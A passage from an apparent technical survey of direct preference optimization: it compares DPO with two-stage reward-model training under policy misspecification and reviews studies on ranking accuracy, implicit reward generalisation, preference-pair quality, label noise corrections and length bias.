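| Two-stage training with the true reward | −1.00 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 |
| Best policy without the restriction | none | 24%, 67%, 9% | 1.58 |

DPO starts to move in the wrong direction once the dataset compares responses 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. IPO has the same turning point, because at the reference model both losses push each pair in proportion to how far its win rate is from 50%. On the 50–5–5 dataset, Gopalan and colleagues report that IPO reached θ = 0.10 and an expected reward of 0.97. Its θ is smaller than DPO's 0.40 mostly because of IPO's scaling, not because IPO is safer. Their figures match the original IPO loss with τ = 1, and halving τ would double the step. DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises a fall in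 the preferred response's probability, also ended at θ = 0.10.

Nothing else is wrong in this example. The labels follow Bradley-Terry and are unlimited in number, the reference model covers every response, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum. The paper's general theory assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for a linear approximation to hold. This example doesn't need that assumption, because the reward differences are exactly proportional to θ. At β = 0.1, comparisons of responses 1 and 3 alone would push θ to 10. The policy would then produce response 1 almost every time, for an expected reward of about 1, although a large negative θ could give nearly 2.

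A one-parameter policy is far more restricted than a language model. The example proves that DPO can be worse than no training at all even with clean data, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Two-stage training on the same policy

Two-stage training does better here because it learns the reward separately. A reward model that can give each response its own score recovers the differences between the rewards 1, 2 and 0 however often each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. Reinforcement learning then optimises θ for those rewards under the usual KL penalty. At β = 1, this gives a θ of about −1.0 and an expected reward of 1.42.

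The policy still can't rank the responses correctly. But two-stage training weights each response by how often the policy generates it, whereas DPO weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. So if the reward model is accurate, a dataset full of comparisons between mediocre responses doesn't distort the second stage.

For large β, Gopalan and colleagues derive the two-stage solution explicitly:

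```
θ* − θ_ref  ≈  (1/β) · F⁻¹ · [ average over π_ref of  r*(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) ]
```

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as its parameters change. The reward enters only through the average in brackets, so two reward functions with the same average lead to the same policy, even if they score individual responses very differently.

### AuxDPO

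Gopalan and colleagues use this fact in AuxDPO, a modified DPO loss. It adds an auxiliary variable δ for each response in the dataset:

```
−log σ( margin + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) )  +  λ · ‖ average of δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) ‖²
```

The δ values let the loss fit reward differences that the policy can't express. The penalty restricts δ to reward changes that would leave the two-stage solution unchanged, so that δ doesn't fit differences the policy should learn. After training, one keeps the policy and discards δ.

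In the three-response example, the restriction requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. Setting θ = −0.5 and δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) reproduces all three reward differences exactly, so the counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 on both the balanced and the unbalanced dataset. It falls short of the exact two-stage solution because β = 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate. At β = 10, the approximate and exact solutions are much closer, at θ = −0.050 and θ = −0.053. AuxDPO also needs comparisons that include response 2, because without them many combinations of θ and δ fit equally well.

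For their language model tests, Gopalan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general preferences, or on 80% of the benchmark they tested it on. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions from subjects such as law and chemistry. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

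| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

They also measured how often each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, training on UltraFeedback changed this accuracy as follows, relative to the untrained model:

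| Model | DPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14% | +20% | +32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14% | +19% | +43% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8% | −6% | +18% |

AuxDPO beat DPO and DPOP on every model, benchmark and training set in this comparison. IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, gaining 14.6% against AuxDPO's 12.5%.

These gains are large, but the authors were testing their own method, and it isn't clear that the gains come from fixing misspecification. The penalty is meant to make a weighted sum of gradients zero, where each gradient has one entry per trainable parameter. With billions of parameters and only a few pairs in a batch, the gradients are almost certainly linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies this exactly, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation avoids this by using a soft penalty and adding a term that keeps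 δ away from zero. The auxiliary variables then give each pair some slack, which might help for another reason, such as reducing the effect of wrong labels.

The tests with fewer trainable parameters give the capacity explanation some support. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter inside it. But AuxDPO also led by 12 points on MMLU-Pro when every parameter was trainable, where a lack of capacity should matter least. AuxDPO also needs more memory. On the busiest GPUs in the 8B runs, it used 82 GiB, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

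### When the reward model is the weaker part

Two-stage training does better in the three-response example because its reward model is perfect. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse cases where the reward model or the policy may be unable to represent its target, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

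| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training does at least as well | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods give the same result, even when neither can express the true reward. Online DPO, which samples new responses from the current policy and has them judged, can then outperform both methods. But Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can't, and there online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to approximate the true objective.

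Their example of ordinary DPO failing with a weak policy uses the same one-parameter family as before, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push θ up, and comparisons of response 2 with response 3 push it down equally hard. With equal numbers of the two comparisons, DPO never moves the policy at any β, and the expected reward stays at 0.67. At β = 0.1, two-stage training would put nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses and get an expected reward of almost 1. Gopalan and colleagues object that this case depends on a symmetric reward. Their own example is stronger in that DPO ends up worse than the reference model.

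The outcome reverses when the same example has an unrestricted policy and a restricted reward model. The reward model now has to score response 3 halfway between the other two, so its best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimise, while DPO recovers the optimal policy.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually the part more likely to fall short. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for an early token has to reflect how the rest of the response will turn out. In the optimal policy, each token's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(q/β), up to normalisation, where

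```
q(token) = β · log( average over the reference model's completions of  exp( reward of the full response / β ) )
```

Even a very simple reward can produce a complicated q, because q also depends on everything the reference model might write next.

They tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another GPT-2 model as the source of true rewards. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The results match the predictions, but the models are very small by current standards, and freezing layers creates a much bigger mismatch than people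 would normally choose.

When data is limited, learning a reward model can be more accurate than DPO even if both networks can represent the correct solution. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, reward learning can reach an error of order k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because q depends on all the features.

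This proof establishes less than the headline claim. The fast rate requires an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. For a practical estimator, the paper proves only an error bound of order √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies when n is at least of order d², and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than d/n. The GPT-2 experiments are more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

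### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures how poorly existing language models fit preference data using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Ranking responses by implicit reward differs because it compares only how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model.

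In the earlier example, the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response with −38. If training moves these to −39.5 and −38.5, the log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the dispreferred response as the preferred one. A model can therefore have high implicit reward accuracy and low ranking accuracy on the same data.

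The paper gives an exact condition for reversing a wrong ranking. Let c be the dispreferred response's lead in log-probability under the reference model, which is 2 in this pair. The policy has to widen the log-ratio gap to at least c, so the implicit reward margin has to reach βc and the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the requirements are:

| Reference model's lead for the dispreferred response | Loss at which the ranking reverses | Share of judges who must prefer the other response for the optimum to reverse it |
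|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Differences in length can easily produce large leads. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by 1, a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer starts with a log-probability 20 lower. The last column follows from the paper's formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by (α/(1−α))^(1/β), where α is the share of judges who prefer the response. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore leave some rankings wrong, because the objective is designed to balance the labels against the reference model.

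The ideal policy's ranking accuracy is a benchmark for real policies. The paper compares it with the accuracy of four 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 and 2024 on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgements per pair. It measures each model's gap from the median ideal accuracy over a range of β values.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Gap | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token | Gap |
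|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 57 | 54% | 98% | 44 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 57 | 53% | 97% | 44 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 53 | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 59 | 53% | 97% | 44 |

The columns marked "per token" show each log-probability divided by the response's length. Without this correction, the models do worse than chance, at least partly because preferred responses tend to be longer.

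The gaps of 19 to 59 points must come partly from differences in training data, so they don't measure lack of capacity alone. The ideal figures assume perfect training on the AlpacaFarm preferences, while the developers trained these models on other or undocumented data. Two of the models, Gemma and Llama 2, also aren't DPO models.

A controlled experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The training loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

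Ranking accuracy did improve substantially long after the validation loss had started to rise. This suggests that the network could represent many of the correct rankings but couldn't learn them through DPO before it began to overfit. A larger model might not fix that, but a reference model that already ranks more pairs correctly would. The paper recommends stronger reference models and fresh responses from the current policy.

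Low ranking accuracy isn't always a problem for the user, because the policy may never write either of the stored responses. The paper also doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy rose with the win rate early in training, but later kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Comparing the implicit reward with a separate reward model

A fairer way to test what DPO has learned from the labels is to compare the accuracy of its implicit reward on new pairs with that of a separate reward model trained from the same network on the same data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other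 datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of them, and DPO's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a larger and less uniform difference with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to maths problems, the average accuracies were:

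| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

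One explanation for the difference is how each model computes its reward. A separate reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for two texts with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the probability of one wording leaves less for the alternatives, including other ways to say the same thing.

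They prove the most extreme form of this effect for single-token responses, assuming that training changes only the output layer. The normalising term cancels in the DPO margin, so an update changes only the output weights of the two compared tokens. Training therefore gives the implicit reward no information about how to rank two tokens absent from the training data, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. A separate reward model can still rank them if their internal representations resemble those of the training responses.

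A small experiment with full training showed the same weakness. Razin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. Both reward types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time because it almost always scored the disagreements higher.

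The same paper challenges the common explanation that DPO ranks responses badly because it also has to learn to write good ones. The researchers trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the separate model's 98.0%, yet the policy couldn't generate a single correct route. This result is compatible with Shi and colleagues' argument about limited policies. A network may learn to tell good responses from bad ones without being able to write the good ones, and a DPO-trained model's quality depends on what it writes.

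No one has yet explained why the implicit reward does better than a separate reward model on maths and code after chat training. The result means that a separate reward model isn't necessarily more accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

For a particular project, one can train a reward model from the same starting network and compare it with the DPO policy on training pairs, held-out pairs and paraphrases. If the reward model can fit the training pairs but the policy can't, the policy may lack capacity, though too little training would give the same result. If the policy fits the training pairs but does worse than the reward model on held-out pairs or paraphrases, it has probably learned the wording of the responses more than their quality. If both do badly, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the starting network.

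## Collecting, selecting and labelling preference pairs

Even a policy that can represent the right preferences will learn the wrong ones from poor data. Anyone building a preference dataset has to decide how good the preferred responses should be, how much worse the rejected ones should be, which prompts to use and how much to trust the labels.

### How good the preferred response should be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a crowd-sourced collection of dialogues. For each prompt, they collected five responses and had a reward model rank them.

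The scores below are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. An AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Preferred / rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
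| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. The gains didn't extend to every skill. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, every model trained on Open Assistant 2 scored below the untrained model.

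Pan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. It holds if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β)
```

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to π_w. Training would then reproduce the preferred responses without improving on them. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve.

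That conclusion is too strong for the values of β that people use. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the optimum can go far beyond the preferred responses. Suppose 30% of preferred responses include a worked example, compared with 20% of both the rejected responses and the reference model's. The optimal policy would include a worked example in 98% of its responses. This amplification helps if the feature makes answers better, but it is just as strong for features that don't.

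### How large the quality gap should be

Improving only the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built further datasets from UltraFeedback in which either the preferred response's quality or the gap changed while the other stayed nearly constant. The last column averages the changes on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval and GSM8K (school maths).

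| Change in the data, in reward-model points | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses from −5.15 to −2.98, large gap | +8.7 | +2.3 |
| Preferred responses from −6.59 to −3.56, small gap | +7.1 | +2.0 |
| Gap from 1.92 to 3.54, same preferred responses | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Gap from 1.34 to 4.51, same preferred responses | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They generated responses with seven Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, giving 21 datasets. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the average quality gap up to a gap of about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses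 were about as good as the starting model's own, better ones added little.

Their best-known result comes from training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. This raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. The preferred responses in the Tülu 3 data had an average rating of 4.44, against 3.98 for those from the 3-billion-parameter model.

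A smaller experiment shows that DPO can push a model beyond both responses in a pair. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training the same model with DPO to prefer three headings over two increased it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The direction of the difference mattered more than the number of headings in either response, and the preference pairs did not indicate a limit on how many headings to add.

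Training on pairs in which the preferred response is better than the rejected one doesn't always improve a model. When Geng and colleagues paired preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model, the model being trained got worse. Both responses lost probability during training, and the researchers suspect this does most harm when both are much better than anything the model writes itself.

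Several differences could partly reconcile the two studies. The narrowest gap that Pan and colleagues tested, 1.34 reward-model points, may lie on the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. If that gap is read as a Bradley-Terry score difference, the preferred response would win 79% of the time. Some of Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred responses may also have been worse than the starting model's own. Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that case, since preferred responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the average only to 59.3.

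The choice of benchmark explains some of the conflict, since the effect of preferred-response quality falls from 7–9 points on AlpacaEval 2 to about 2 elsewhere. It can't explain all of it, because Geng and colleagues' inexpensive pairs also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1 to 32.8. How each group obtained its better responses may also contribute. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to choose among five candidates, and the AI judge in AlpacaEval may rate the same kinds of responses highly. Geng and colleagues relied on model size, without selecting among candidates.

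Both studies support using preferred responses that are at least as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. It remains unclear whether improving the preferred responses further is worth the cost. A small pilot with the intended model and benchmark would be more informative than either study's average result.

### Which prompts to include

There is much less evidence about prompt variety. UltraFeedback gave much larger gains than Open Assistant 2 in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but it had nine times as many prompts and its responses came from different sources. Neither they nor Geng and colleagues varied the range of prompts while holding everything else constant.

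The case for varied prompts therefore rests mostly on how DPO works. Training also changes behaviour on prompts outside the dataset, and nothing in the data corrects those changes. Duplicate prompts add weight to one kind of request without widening the range. Developers often sample prompts from the data used for earlier training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this and adding a separate set of safety prompts.

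### What a flipped label does

A label is flipped if it names the worse response as the winner. If each label flips independently with probability ε, a response that judges truly prefer with probability p wins in the data with probability

```
p_observed = (1 − ε) · p  +  ε · (1 − p)
```

*ROPO* (2024) proves that the optimal DPO policy predicts this noisy probability instead of the true one. If everyone prefers the same response and 10% of labels flip, that response is the labelled winner 90% of the time. The best margin is then ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. With clean labels it would be infinite. The table shows the best margin for other cases.

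| True preference | Clean labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If fewer than half the labels flip, each pair keeps its correct order, but strong preferences shrink much more than weak ones. This uneven shrinkage makes the labels violate the Bradley-Terry model even if the true preferences follow it. For three responses with consecutive scores 2.2 apart, flipping 10% of the labels changes the sum of the log-odds around the triangle from zero to 0.94. A triangle test can therefore fail because of careless labelling as well as complicated preferences.

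These figures describe averages over many labels, but most datasets have one label per pair. The loss on a mislabelled pair keeps falling as the margin grows in the wrong direction, and only similar pairs with correct labels can counteract this effect.

DPO also gives mislabelled pairs more weight as the model improves. When the model favours the better response by an implicit reward margin of 2.2, the gradient weight is 0.1β for a correct label and 0.9β for a flipped one. If there are nine correct labels for each flipped one, the gradients cancel at this margin (ln 9 ≈ 2.2) and training settles there.

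### Two corrected losses

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels. It treats each one as correct with probability 1 − ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Write m for the margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred, L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss and L(−m) for the loss with the label reversed:

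```
L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · L(m)  +  ε · L(−m)

L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) · L(m)  −  ε · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)
```

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The cDPO loss doesn't have this property.

The table below compares the losses, with ε = 0.1, on the pair from the first worked example, which has a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. The weights multiply the usual DPO update, so a negative weight pushes the margin down. The last two rows assume that everyone truly prefers the same response.

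| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at a margin of 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Weight at a margin of 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Loss at a margin of 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| Weight at a margin of 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Best margin with one correct label | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |
| Best margin with many labels, 10% of them flipped | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |

The cDPO loss keeps the margin finite even when a pair has only one label. When a pair has many noisy labels, the flipped labels already weaken the measured preference, and cDPO shrinks it further. The rDPO loss corrects for label noise on average and recovers the clean target, which is infinite for a unanimous pair. On any single pair, its loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, so it does not stop margins from growing indefinitely. If a pair's only label is wrong, rDPO also pushes harder in the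 wrong direction than DPO does.

Correcting for flipped labels doesn't recover the lost information. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, rDPO with a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are flipped, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

### Results at different noise rates

Chowdhury and colleagues used each loss to train GPT-2 Large to write positive completions of film reviews, with 10,000 training pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.90 for SLiC. rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. The task is unusually easy, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

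The correction works less well on general chat data. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

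| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO did worse than making no correction at all. The two methods at the bottom adjust each pair separately. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1. It trusts a label fully unless the policy's margin clearly contradicts it. A reliability of ½ ignores the pair and 0 reverses it. PLC-DPO, an earlier method, estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied and mixes the corresponding losses.

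Both methods got these results without finding most of the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of them, and at least half of its flags fell on labels that Luo and colleagues hadn't flipped. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, although it put no more of its correction on flipped pairs than random choice would. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no added flips. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or limiting large margins in some other helpful way.

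Luo and colleagues prove that no method can identify every flipped label from one label per pair unless the true margins grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 20,000 pairs, the theorem's sufficient condition is a margin of about 10 on every pair, which means every preference is nearly certain. When a pair is close, a single label doesn't distinguish an honest minority opinion from a mistake.

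How quickly noise does damage also depends on how clearly the model distinguishes the examples. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this for DPO, IPO and SLiC. In its simplified setting, each prompt belongs to one of two groups with opposite preferred answers. If the model's internal representations of the groups are compact and far apart, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate ε approaches 50%. If the groups' representations overlap, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² and rises sharply as the groups become less compact.

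They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to agree or disagree with statements about AI behaviour, at flip rates from 0 to 50%. The distance between the groups' average embeddings was 18.3 for one behaviour and 5.1 for another. With all three losses, accuracy withstood a higher flip rate for the first behaviour. These tasks require only a choice between two fixed answers, so they show when a model can recognise a preference despite noise, but not how well it would write.

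Disagreement between labellers isn't always harmful. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, and it agreed with the "larger model wins" rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the simple rule. Many of the disputed pairs were probably close in quality, where a wrong label does little harm, whereas random flips also mislabel pairs in which one response is clearly better.

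Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, then measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one. The angle was 0.59 radians for DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, against 0.15 with correct labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem with Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless data. When flips depended on response length and affected at least 20% of pairs, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO.

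### Bias towards longer responses

Length is the best-studied systematic bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. Yet after DPO training, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as either, and smaller values of β produced longer answers.

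The formula for the optimal policy suggests how a length difference of 4 tokens can grow to 75. Suppose response lengths follow exponential distributions with these two averages, the reference model's lengths match those of the rejected responses, and length is unrelated to everything else. The optimal policy's responses would then average 84 tokens at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1. Real lengths don't fit these assumptions exactly, and training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but at β = 0.1 the formula raises a small bias to the tenth power, which makes it much larger.

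The bias is hard to see in the stored pairs. In the same calculation, 100 extra tokens raise the implicit reward by only 0.06. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the dataset's responses, but on responses the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward.

Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

```
L = −log σ( margin + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )
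```

Here |y| is the number of tokens. When the preferred response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has to change less. With α = 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one gets a gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.38 without the term. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.50.

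Park and colleagues compared this loss with plain DPO runs whose answers had the same average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-regularised models had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and about 15% higher on summarisation. This comparison is stronger evidence than the overall win rates, which changed little, because GPT-4 favours longer answers.

Later evidence on length corrections is mixed. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the extra tokens of longer responses, and reports answers 10–40% shorter with better performance. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset with human labels. Plain DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Park and colleagues' loss removed 77–89% of this increase, but overcorrected and left the policies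 favouring shorter responses on held-out pairs. SamPO, another correction, produced longer answers than plain DPO.

No one knows the right answer length in preference data, because a longer answer is sometimes better. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, the AI judge ranked the methods in exactly the order of their answer lengths. BA-DPO's method scored 6.1 against DPO's 6.5, which could reflect lower quality or just shorter answers.

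### Filtering pairs

Most projects discard some pairs before training. For the helpfulness data behind LLM-jp-4, an AI judge scored several candidate responses from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best with the worst. They kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Without a length limit, pairing the highest and lowest scores would also select for any bias the judge has towards long answers.

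The amount of plainly defective data varies widely. *SP^2DPO* (2026) removed 11 duplicates and 101 records with empty fields from 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, less than 0.2% of the total. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) cut a reasoning dataset by 45%, from 3,000 pairs to 1,659, by dropping repeated prompts and pairs whose two responses reached the same final answer. The researchers then generated 2,475 new pairs, so the later results don't isolate the effect of the removal.

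*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) reports results before and after filtering for a model that detects polarising text. Removing duplicates and pairs with very different lengths cut the data from 721 pairs to 330. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.780 before DPO. It fell to 0.764 after training on all the pairs and rose to 0.789 after training on the filtered ones. Compared with the model before DPO, training on the full set more than halved the missed cases but doubled the false alarms. This looks more like a shift in how readily the model labels text as polarising than a general loss of skill. Training on a random sample of 330 pairs would show whether the choice of pairs mattered or just their number.

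Researchers disagree about which valid pairs to keep. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with the largest margins, which they calculate by combining scores from external reward models with DPO's implicit reward. They report that iterative DPO improves by roughly 3% with 25% of the newly generated data. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: training converges faster on pairs where the rewards and the policy's probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead selects pairs that are difficult for DPO, and reports better results than selecting by large margins.

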